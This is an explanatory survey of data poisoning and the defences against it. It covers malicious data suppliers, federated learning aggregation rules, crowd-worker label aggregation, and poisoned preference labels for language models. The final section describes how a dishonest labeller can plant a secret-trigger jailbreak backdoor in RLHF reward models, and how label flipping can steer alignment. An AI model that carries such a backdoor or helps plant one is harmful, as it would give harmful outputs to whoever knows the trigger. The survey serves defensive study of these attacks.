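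| Ten suppliers, one corrupt | 0.0137 | 0.0401 |
| Ten suppliers, two corrupt | 0.0175 | 0.0603 |
| Ten suppliers, three corrupt | 0.0214 | 0.0808 |
| One supplier known to be honest | 0.0316 | 0.0632 |

If two of the ten suppliers are corrupt, the guarantee for using all ten is only slightly better than for using one honest supplier, and if three are corrupt, it is worse. These are worst-case limits, so actual errors could be much lower. Even so, adding nine unknown suppliers may not help a company that has one it can fully trust.

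The filter works without a count of the corrupt suppliers, even if the attacker knows how it works and can see everyone's data. But most suppliers must be honest. If five honest suppliers agree with each other and so do five corrupt ones, nothing in the data shows which group is honest. The honest suppliers must also draw their photographs from the same distribution, or the filter may reject an honest supplier whose photographs come from an unusual place.

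### Why merging first removes the protection

Konstantinov and colleagues use a rare type of item to prove that merging the datasets first destroys the guarantee. Suppose each of the nine honest suppliers has ten photographs of a rare warning sign, 90 in total, and supplier 7 sends 90 photographs of the same sign with the wrong label. In the merged data, half of these photographs have one label and half the other. The dataset would look the same if the second label were correct and the attacker had supplied the first, so no training method can do better than guess which label is correct.

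The supplier column breaks the tie, since nine suppliers use one label and only one uses the other. The discrepancy also exposes supplier 7. A model that labels the rare sign correctly makes no mistakes on it in the honest suppliers' data but disagrees with 90 of supplier 7's 1,000 labels, so the discrepancy is at least 0.09.

More photographs don't help once the company has merged the data, because supplier 7 can keep the numbers equal. For any method that merges first, the paper constructs a case in which the probability that the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) is more than one in twenty. With two corrupt suppliers out of ten, this error bound is about 3%, however many photographs each supplier sends.

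Adding suppliers doesn't solve the problem either if each one sends only a little data. Suppose 1,000 suppliers send ten photographs each, 200 of them are corrupt, and one photograph in a hundred shows the rare sign. Only about 76 of the 800 honest suppliers will have a picture of it. For each of these, a corrupt supplier can send an identical set of photographs with the rare sign's label reversed. The company then sees equal numbers of suppliers giving the correct and reversed labels, and the other honest suppliers have no photographs of the sign to break the tie. If the number of suppliers doubles and a fifth are still corrupt, both groups double and the tie remains.

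If each supplier sent 1,000 photographs instead, almost all 800 honest suppliers would have the rare sign, and the 200 corrupt ones couldn't match that number, so the company needs more data per supplier. The theorem shows that the error can stay above α/(8m) however many suppliers join. With ten photographs each and a fifth of the suppliers corrupt, that lower bound is 0.25%, much lower than the upper limit the filter guarantees. The actual error from having many small suppliers lies somewhere between the two. Adding suppliers helps if the number of corrupt ones stays fixed, because their share shrinks, but an attacker can prevent that by creating Sybil accounts.

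### Making the filter work on real datasets

The 2020 filter removes a supplier only if its data is almost certainly corrupt, so the threshold for removal is very high. With ten suppliers, 1,000 photographs each and 95% confidence, one version of the paper's bound gives a threshold of at least 0.23. Supplier 7 could mislabel a fifth of its photographs and usually still pass.

Iofinova and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments, where the filter had "almost no effect". Their own method, FLEA, compares suppliers by rank and needs no fixed threshold. With ten suppliers, it works as follows:

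1. For each supplier, list its distances from all ten suppliers, including a distance of zero from itself.
2. Sort the distances and take the sixth smallest as the supplier's score.
3. Keep the six suppliers with the lowest scores, and train on their data.

An honest supplier has a low score because at least five others resemble it. A harmful supplier can resemble at most four other corrupt ones, so its sixth-smallest distance must be to an honest supplier and is therefore large. FLEA was designed for decisions about people, so its distance adds two measures of fairness to discrepancy. The more important one compares how unequally a model treats two groups, such as men and women, on each of two datasets, and takes the largest difference that any model produces. Poison that makes a model discriminate may leave its average error almost unchanged, so discrepancy alone could miss it.

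The researchers split each of four standard datasets into five sources, let an attacker corrupt two, and tested eleven settings, including one with no corruption. The table gives each method's lowest average accuracy across these settings.

| Dataset | Examples | Everything merged | 2020 filter | FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,841 | 66.2% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
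| COMPAS | 6,171 | 63.1% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| Drugs | 1,885 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The 2020 filter did better than merging on only the largest dataset, while FLEA did nearly as well as training on the honest sources alone on all four. But the tests used only linear models and included no attacks designed to evade FLEA. Iofinova and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee that allows honest sources to differ slightly, with an extra error that grows with the difference.

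FLEA ranks suppliers and discards the lowest-ranked, so with ten suppliers it discards four even if all are honest. Being discarded is therefore no evidence of wrongdoing, and a company that pays for photographs might not accept losing honest suppliers' work. FLEA also trains two small classifiers for every pair of suppliers, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten suppliers to almost half a million with 1,000.

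*ALIVE* (2026) addresses the risk of wrongly excluding honest suppliers. It separates a temporary warning, which can lapse if later data looks better, from a lasting request to act against a source. False alarms build up over repeated tests, so the method limits the chance of making even one false lasting request, however often the company checks. But a request counts as false only if the source's true disagreement was below the threshold the company chose. An honest supplier with unusual data can exceed that threshold, and the method doesn't show why a source disagrees.

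### Looking for agreement between language models

Discrepancy is harder to apply to language models, because a written answer usually isn't simply right or wrong. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) instead compare what models learn from each source. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data, have the copies write new answers together, and train a fresh copy on those answers.

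The copies generate one word, or part of a word, at a time. Under the simplest rule, the software gives each candidate word the lowest probability that any copy assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose supplier 7's data promotes a company called Acme, and two copies are generating the next word.

| Next word | Supplier 3's copy | Supplier 7's copy | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
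|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69% | 30% | 49.5% | 73% |
| No | 30% | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| Acme | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 2% |

Averaging leaves Acme with almost a third of the probability, while the lowest-probability rule nearly removes it. A second rule compares how fine-tuning changed each word's probability in each copy. If every copy moved a word's probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability.

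In one experiment, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model included the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either opening word. In another, the sources carried a hidden preference for pandas or eagles in lists of numbers that never mentioned the animals, so a content filter would have had little to find. The final model kept the joke in 86% of answers and named the two animals only about half a percentage point more often than the base model did. Merging the datasets instead preserved more of the unwanted behaviour in both experiments.

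The researchers also trained four copies to recognise what users were asking for, and trained some of them on bad medical advice as well. Even when three of the four had trained on it, only 2.5–5.0% of the final model's medical answers were bad. This worked without an honest majority because the rule required all four to agree, so one copy without the bad training could block the others. But the copies with the same type of medical data used identical examples and differed only in the randomness of training, so they were much more alike than copies trained on data from four separate suppliers would be.

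Requiring every supplier to agree also removes useful behaviour that even one supplier didn't teach. When only three of four sources included the jokes, this rule produced none in 128 answers. Requiring only three to agree produced 104, but made the method easier to poison. Bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad copy to 13 with two and 36 with three. The company therefore needs to require agreement from more suppliers than might share the same poison, but no more than the number that teach the skill it wants.

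This method reduces the effect of supplier 7's poison without identifying supplier 7. None of the three main experiments included a hidden trigger, and Narang and colleagues haven't tested the rule against attackers who adapt to it. They also warn that agreement shows how many sources support a behaviour, not whether the behaviour is correct, and that one party can create agreement by posing as several suppliers.

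## How can a check tell an unusual honest contributor from a malicious one?

Supplier 5 works in the mountains, where snow covers half the signs it photographs. Its data will look different from everyone else's in almost any comparison, though nothing is wrong with it. Real differences between honest sources, caused by place, equipment, population or task, are called heterogeneity. If these differences are larger than the changes an attacker makes, a check that looks for unusual data will mostly flag honest contributors.

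### How much honest datasets differ

In their 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment, Torralba and Efros mixed images from 12 widely used collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection each image came from. It did far better than chance, which they attributed to differences in scenery, photographic style and framing.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger and more varied collections. They took a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (pictures from Common Crawl). Their classifier named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 possible ways to choose three collections from six. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three. When they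 instead split one collection at random into several pretend datasets, no pattern distinguished the datasets, so the classifier could only memorise individual images.

Twenty experts who played the game with the same three collections averaged only 45.4%, which made Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspect that the classifiers were using something other than the pictures' content. They found that much of the classifiers' accuracy came from image size. Training software resizes every picture to the same dimensions, but this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size, and each collection has its own typical sizes. The researchers gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture and enlarging it again before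 training weakened the traces and cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without telling the software which collection each image came from. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. They conclude that the collections barely differ in content. This may overstate the similarity, because a simple classifier trained on the same content features still scored 67%. Either the features kept some traces of resizing, or the contents differ in ways that the grouping missed.

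Suppose the road-sign company's supplier 7 adds yellow stickers to 5% of its photographs and otherwise sends the same mix as supplier 3. In a two-way comparison, even a perfect classifier would name the right supplier for only 52.5% of the test photographs, because the other 95% of supplier 7's photographs look like supplier 3's. That is just below the 52.6% needed to raise an alarm at the usual 5% level with 1,000 test photographs. Two honest suppliers with different cameras would probably be much easier to tell apart. If so, no accuracy threshold could flag supplier 7 without also flagging the honest suppliers.

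The company can remove some irrelevant differences by converting all photographs to the same size and format before comparing them. It can also compare them using discrepancy, a measure that ignores differences that don't affect a model's errors. Neither step removes the snow from supplier 5's pictures, and a model may well make more mistakes on the snowy ones.

### What theory allows when honest sources differ

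Konstantinov and colleagues could guarantee a good shared model because they assumed that every honest supplier photographs the same population of signs. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, proved that the guarantee fails without that assumption, even with unlimited data and only one attacker.

Suppose suppliers 1 and 2 photograph only a rare tram sign, which the other eight suppliers never see. Supplier 1 labels it "tram crossing" and supplier 2 labels it "no entry". One of them is lying, but the data would be the same whichever one it was. A method that trains one classifier for everyone has to choose a label, and it can't do better than a coin toss. The honest suppliers differ only in which signs they photograph, not in how they would label them, but that difference leaves one of them without a majority to back up its label.

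The company could avoid the problem by training one model that fits supplier 1's labels and another that fits supplier 2's. The honest supplier gets a correct model, and the liar's false labels affect only the liar's own model. Qiao's example is speech recognition, where users have different accents and each could have a personal model. Separate models wouldn't help a company whose cars all need the same classifier.

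Training a separate model for each of n users would take n times the data needed for one user, so Qiao's method shares data where it can. It looks for a model that fits the data of at least nine tenths of the remaining users, gives it to every user for whom it works well on fresh examples, and repeats the process with the rest. Once attackers could make up more than a tenth of those left, it trains a model for each remaining user alone. If a share η of users is malicious, the total data needed is proportional to ηn + ln n. With 1,000 users and 1% of them malicious, that is about 17 times the data for one user instead of 1,000 times, ignoring constants. The method is slow because it searches through possible sets of honest users, and the number of sets grows exponentially. Qiao conjectures that no fast method can save data on this scale.

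An attacker can also stay close to what an honest source would send. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who controls k of m sources and may change each one's data only by a limited amount p. If p is 0.1, for example, 90% of the data might still be honest. Take any unwanted outcome that has a probability μ without an attack, such as a model that misreads a certain stop sign. The researchers proved that some attack always raises this probability to at least

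μ^(1 − p·k/m).

Suppose the outcome has a 10% chance and the attacker controls two of ten suppliers. The chance rises to 12.6% if the attacker changes half the data from each of those two, and to 15.8% if the attacker changes all of it. These increases are modest, but the formula gives only what an attacker can always achieve, and a particular system may be much more vulnerable.

The attack needs no false labels. In the 2018 version of the paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, the attacker chooses among examples that an honest source could have sent and favours those more likely to lead to the unwanted outcome. Inspecting each example would therefore reveal nothing. Comparing whole datasets might reveal the shift in the mix, but only if p is larger than the ordinary differences between honest suppliers. If a company tolerates more variation so that it can accept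 supplier 5's data, supplier 7 can also shift its mix further without being detected.

### When contributors keep their data

Hospitals often can't share patient records, so they use federated learning, in which contributors train a model together without handing over their data. A server sends everyone the current model. Each contributor trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the changes to the model's weights. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and the cycle repeats.

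The server can't inspect anyone's records, and a malicious contributor can send any numbers. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single contributor can make a plain average equal any value it chooses. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine updates, and those methods treat unusual contributors very differently.

Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, changes the model using the update closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most f malicious contributors out of n, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to that update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then applies the one with the lowest score. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, and its proof assumes that honest contributors all draw their data from the same distribution.

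A coordinate-wise median sorts the values contributors sent for each weight and uses the middle one. Like Krum, it limits the influence of outliers.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, made nearly the opposite assumption, that Sybil accounts' updates should resemble each other more than honest updates do because the accounts share a goal. Their rule, FoolsGold, adds up each contributor's updates over time and compares every pair of totals using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for totals that point the same way and 0 for totals at right angles. Contributors whose totals are too similar lose influence. Another step, called pardoning, reduces the penalty for a contributor that only slightly resembles a suspicious one.

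In Cao, Fang and colleagues' *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains on its own small verified dataset and compares the resulting update with each contributor's. A contributor's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server scales all updates to the same length, so that nobody gains influence by sending larger numbers, and then averages them, weighted by trust score.

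A small example shows how much these rules disagree. Five suppliers train a model with two weights, and the server expects at most one attacker. Suppliers 1 to 4 photograph towns, and supplier 5 photographs snowy mountain roads. The example uses two alternative trusted sets for FLTrust. One contains only town photographs and gives the update (5, 0), while the other also includes photographs of snow and gives (3, 3).

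| Supplier | Update | Krum score (lowest wins) | FoolsGold weight | FLTrust score, towns only | FLTrust score, towns and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (5, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 4 | (6, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 5 | (0, 5) | 66 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Krum selects supplier 2's update, (5, 1), and the median gives the same result, so neither result reflects supplier 5's update. FoolsGold ignores the four similar suppliers and uses only supplier 5's update, (0, 5). Under FLTrust, supplier 5's influence depends on whether the trusted set includes snow.

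The numbers alone don't show which rule is right. If supplier 5 is an attacker working alone, Krum has protected the model and FoolsGold has given the attacker control of it. If suppliers 1 to 4 are Sybil accounts, FoolsGold is right and Krum has chosen an attacker. If all five are honest, both rules have discarded good data.

Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, so honest contributors have more room to differ than in this example. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits and faces with ten honest contributors and five Sybils. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when the honest contributors all drew from the same mix of data. FoolsGold also withstood 990 Sybils against ten honest contributors. It did worst against a lone attacker, and in a test on network traffic it wrongly penalised an honest contributor for resembling the attacker.

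Another of their experiments shows how vulnerable a rare group can be. Ten honest contributors each held images of a different digit, so only one had any 1s. Two Sybils then submitted 1s labelled as 7s. With plain averaging, the final model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, because the other nine honest contributors had no 1s to counter the attackers' labels. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, did poorly with data divided this way because the honest updates differed more from each other than the Sybils' did, so it removed honest contributors.

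FLTrust can work even without an honest majority. With 60% of contributors malicious, Cao and colleagues used it and fewer than 100 trusted examples to train a digit classifier. Its error rate was 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. But the trusted data must not differ too much from the contributors' combined data. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) adds that regulated institutions such as banks and hospitals can't always give the server a clean dataset.

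### Results on real hospital data

Most tests of these rules artificially divide a standard dataset among dozens of contributors. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used data as real hospitals hold it, with heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and pictures of skin lesions from six centres. The table gives results with no attacker present and every contributor counting equally. Scores are percentages, except in the breast-cancer column, where they measure how well the model ranks patients by risk on a scale up to 100.

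| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Krum did badly because it uses only one contributor's update at a time. For breast cancer, it chose Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, over four times as often as it would have if it had chosen all regions equally. Centred clipping limits how far any update can move the model but doesn't reject any contributor, and it barely reduced performance.

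The median reduced the influence of the most unusual contributor, which wasn't always the smallest. For heart disease, it was a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, whose influence fell to about half of an equal share. For skin lesions, it was the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the pictures. Weighting hospitals by their number of patients didn't solve the problem. The Swiss hospital then had no influence on the median, while the largest skin centre completely determined it. Accuracy at the second-largest skin centre fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average.

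Malkani also separated the damage a hospital does by attacking from the loss of its honest data, by training once with the hospital attacking and once without it. The results show how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed attack. Under plain averaging, leaving out Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and letting it attack lowered accuracy by a further 7.2. A server that wants the best average accuracy should therefore exclude Cleveland only if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 8.2/(8.2 + 7.2), or about 53%. For the largest breast-cancer region, where the two figures were 3.8 and 18.8, the threshold is about 17%. These thresholds apply only to attacks that lower general accuracy, like the reversed labels and random noise in the experiment, and a backdoor could justify more caution.

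On the heart data, an attack designed to stay within the normal spread of honest updates lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when updates were combined by median, but left it almost unchanged when they were combined by plain average. Malkani's models were simple linear ones, so larger networks might respond differently. Defences can also differ widely in performance on unevenly divided data. In one comparison in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), the best method beat the runner-up by 10 to 14 points under an attack that exploits differences between honest contributors.

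### Who pays for false alarms, and what can be done

When a server excludes an honest hospital, that hospital's own patients may lose the most. In Malkani's tests, excluding a hospital lowered a model's accuracy by up to 34 points on that hospital's heart patients, and excluding a centre lowered it by up to 42 points on that centre's skin images. A rural hospital with older equipment is more likely to look unusual, and there are fewer similar hospitals whose data could corroborate its own. Speakers of minority languages face the same risk in speech data. Qiao notes that a model can be right on 99.9% of the data and still fail badly for the remaining 0.1% of users. A company that looks only at average accuracy may not notice that it has excluded them.

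One remedy is to compare contributors within peer groups, such as rural hospitals with other rural hospitals. This removes many innocent differences, but it also makes a majority easier to fake. An attacker who would need six accounts to outnumber five honest hospitals needs only two in a group with one honest member. Contributors therefore shouldn't choose their own group. The server could assign groups using information that is hard to fake, such as a hospital's licence. This approach doesn't help a hospital with no peers, which is in the same position as the supplier with the tram sign.

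Another remedy is to blend updates before looking for outliers. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), the server divides contributors into small random groups, averages each group's updates and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. An unusual honest update then stands out less. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so with ten contributors, two attackers and groups of two, the malicious share can rise from 20% of the updates to 40% of the averages. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) also shows that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences. With only four hospitals, there are too few groups for the method to work.

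FLEA, the filter that ranks suppliers by their distance from the others, tolerates some honest variation. Iofinova and colleagues tested it on US census data divided by state into 51 sources, with gender as the protected characteristic. They corrupted between 5 and 25 sources. With up to 20 corrupted, FLEA matched the accuracy of a model trained only on the honest sources, about 75%. With 25 corrupted, its worst accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on all the sources combined.

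The proof behind FLEA is harder to apply when a group is small, because it requires the honest sources to differ from the target population by less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share of that population. If men and women are equally common, the sources may differ by up to 2.8%. If the group to be protected makes up 9% of the population, they may differ by only 0.5%. FLEA's fairness also applies to the people the model judges, not to the contributors, and the filter discards 25 of the 51 sources even when all are honest. That did little harm with census data, because the states resemble each other. It could do much more harm if one discarded source held nearly all the recordings of a minority language.

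Human reviewers can find facts that numerical comparisons miss. An employee who opens supplier 5's photographs will see the snow and can check the recorded locations against a map. Review is harder in federated learning, where the data stays with the contributor, so an auditor would have to visit or rely on the hospital's own staff. Review also costs more for the contributors most likely to need it, because checking recordings in a minority language requires someone who speaks it. A company under pressure may drop the data to save money.

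The company can at least avoid repeating the same review. If its staff photograph some mountain signs themselves and add them to the trusted set, supplier 5 will no longer look suspicious merely because of the snow. In the example with two weights, that change raised the supplier's FLTrust score from 0 to 0.71. Using supplier 5's own photographs would be cheaper, but it would let a supplier under suspicion help set the standard it is judged by.

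## What does agreement among crowd workers show?

The road-sign company's suppliers rarely photograph the same sign, so their data is hard to compare. Crowd workers, who label photographs online for small payments, are easier to compare because the company can give several of them the same photograph. If they agree and each worked independently, the label is probably right.

### Test questions and repeated labels

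The company can check a worker by mixing in test questions, which are photographs whose labels it already knows. Suppose it uses 20 of them and a worker must label at least 16 correctly to pass. A worker who labels 90% of photographs correctly has about a 4% chance of failing, and one who labels 60% correctly has about a 5% chance of passing. The test therefore removes most careless workers.

An attacker who lies about only one kind of sign is harder to catch. If that sign appears in 2% of photographs and the company picks its 20 test questions at random, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them shows it. Even if one does, a single wrong answer wouldn't fail the attacker. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, add that test questions don't suit open-ended tasks such as translation, which have many good answers, and may fail when participants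 collude.

With repeated labelling, several workers label each photograph and the company uses the majority's answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority's answer is right 89.6% of the time with three workers and 94.2% with five. If the workers copy each other, it is right 80% of the time however many workers there are.

Repeated labelling also reduces the share of photographs that attackers can mislabel. Suppose attackers run 5% of the accounts and everyone else labels correctly. With one label per photograph, up to 5% of labels can be false. With three workers chosen at random for each photograph, the attackers have a majority on only 0.7% of photographs. The company pays three times as much for labelling. The protection fails if workers can choose their own photographs, because the attackers can then all pick the same ones.

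### Estimating error rates without known answers

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, but crowdsourcing researchers have since adopted the method widely. For the road-sign company, it works like this:

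1. Give each photograph the label that most workers chose.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these labels to estimate the worker's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method estimates how often each worker gives each wrong answer for each true label. With ten types of sign, that is 90 numbers per worker. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), estimating so many numbers often leads to overfitting on small datasets. The simplest version uses one accuracy figure per worker.

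Suppose three workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 must say whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Worker 1 says yes, and workers 2 and 3 say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these three responses is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072.

If the true answer is no, it is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048.

The probability of yes is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.048) = 0.6, although the majority said no.

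*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that this calculation amounts to a weighted vote. A worker with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), so worker 1 has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 1.79 combined. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time, such as a consistent liar, has a weight of −2.20 and is as informative as worker 1.

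An attacker who lies selectively is more dangerous. By labelling ordinary signs correctly, the attacker can reach 95% accuracy and a weight of 2.94. Two honest workers with 80% accuracy have a combined weight of only 2.77, so the attacker can outvote them on the few photographs where the attacker lies. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the method assumes each worker's behaviour is constant. It therefore has no defence against this attack.

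Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority voting when its assumptions roughly hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with twelve workers and three answers per item. With five expert and seven mediocre workers, the method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. In a harder test, where two workers were adversarial and error rates depended on the true category, the method recovered 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

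Majority voting can also perform better. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which some workers know only one type of item and the rest know only another. For example, a worker might recognise British road signs but not American ones, so a single set of error rates can't describe their performance on both.

The answers alone also can't show whether the labels are reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that if every label is reversed and every worker's error rates are changed to match, the model fits the answers equally well. To choose between the two versions, the company has to know that a particular worker is informative or assume that most are.

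### When workers copy each other

The method also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose worker 3 starts copying worker 2, so both are right 80% of the time and always agree. When they say no and worker 1 says yes, the company has only two independent opinions. The table shows how the answer depends on whether the company counts them as two or three.

| Treatment of workers 2 and 3 | Probability of yes |
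|---|---|
| As one worker with accuracy 0.8 | 69% |
| As two independent workers, each with accuracy 0.8 | 36% |
| With accuracies that Dawid and Skene's method estimates from the answers | 0% |

The first row is correct. The last row is the worst because the method treats copying as evidence of skill. Workers 2 and 3 always form a majority, so in step 2 both appear to be right every time. Worker 1 agrees with them on 74% of photographs and so appears to be 74% accurate instead of 90%, and repeating the steps does not change these estimates.

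Test scores wouldn't expose the copying either, since worker 3's score would rise from 60% to 80%. The company should count the questions that both workers get wrong. On 100 yes-or-no test questions, two independent workers with 80% accuracy would both be wrong on about four. If one copied the other, both would be wrong on about 20.

More opinions don't necessarily reduce errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied language models that judge other models' answers and often share training data. They prove that even if each judge is right more often than not, a method that assumes the judges err independently can keep making the same share of errors however many judges are added. This is because most of the judges sometimes make the same mistake, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming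 evidence.

### When few workers are reliable

Steinhardt and colleagues asked what a company can learn when only a small share of its workers is reliable and the others may collude. In their setting, workers rate the quality of items and the company wants to keep the best ones. The company also rates a few items itself after the workers have finished, so they can't adapt to its ratings.

Reliable workers should rank the items in roughly the same order, so they should form a large group with similar ratings. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The company rates a few random items itself and uses the group whose ratings match its own best. Two workers have seldom rated the same items, so their ratings are hard to compare directly. The algorithm instead searches for a small number of rating patterns that together account for everyone's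 ratings.

If fewer than half of the workers are reliable, the company needs its own ratings, because attackers could form an equally consistent group by copying the reliable workers' pattern of ratings and applying it to different items.

Let α be the share of reliable workers, β the share of items the company wants to keep, and ε the loss of average quality it will accept. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of ratings needed is

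1/(βα³ε⁴) from each worker and 1/(βε²) from the company.

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both can still be large. If α is 0.2 and β and ε are 0.1, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings per worker and 1,000 for the company. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per worker could probably be lower. They prove that an honest majority isn't strictly necessary, but their theorem isn't a practical method. It also assumes that reliable workers make independent errors, and it guarantees quality only on average.

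### Paying workers for informative agreement

Peer prediction uses agreement to set workers' pay when the company has no correct answers to check against. The simplest scheme pays two workers whenever their answers match. But if both say "stop sign" every time without looking at the image, they always match and earn the most possible. This is an equilibrium because neither worker could earn more by switching to honest answers while the other doesn't, but their answers give the company no information about the images.

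A better scheme pays two workers according to how often they agree on the same photograph, minus how often one's answer on one photograph matches the other's answer on a different photograph. Suppose half the photographs show stop signs and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time. They agree on the same photograph 68% of the time, and their answers on different photographs match 50% of the time, so their score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Workers who always say "stop sign" score zero because they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, and workers who guess at random also score zero.

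The uninformative equilibria still exist under this scheme, because an honest worker whose partner always says "stop sign" also scores zero. But workers no longer earn more from them than from honesty. They can earn more by sharing a shortcut. If half the photographs are in portrait format and both workers say "stop sign" only for those, they always agree on the same photograph and agree half the time on different ones. Their score is 0.50, almost three times what they would earn by looking at the signs. The scheme rewards any information the workers share, even if the company didn't ask about it. It also gives attackers little reason to be honest if they care more about the poisoned model than about the pay.

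### Poisoning preference labels for language models

Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels. To make a label, a worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model.

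In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest worker who put a secret trigger in prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. When the worker poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, the reward model preferred the harmless answer in 44% of cases with the trigger, down from 75%. Without the trigger, the reward model's accuracy held up even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. Planting the backdoor in the finished chatbot was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons.

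Rando and Tramèr used an Anthropic dataset in which the worker who wrote each prompt also chose between the answers, so there was no second opinion to check that choice against. They suggest having one worker write the prompt and another judge the answers. If 200 workers had each contributed an equal share of the comparisons, one malicious worker could have poisoned 0.5% of them, while poisoning 5% would have taken ten.

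More recent studies consider attackers who can flip labels but can't write prompts or answers. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started from an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, then looked for smaller sets of flips that would have a similar effect. They could reduce the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. On the larger dataset, the smaller attack was often weaker. For example, it made one model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%. Fewer flips are needed because many comparisons in a large dataset have overlapping effects, which gives an attacker some choice about which labels to flip.

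In tests on synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues also varied the number of labels per comparison, which barely changed the share of labels the attacker had to flip. Repeated labelling gave little protection because the reward model trained on every label and no step compared different workers' answers.

An attacker still has to flip more preference labels to move a model further. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the number of flips needed for simple models trained with DPO.

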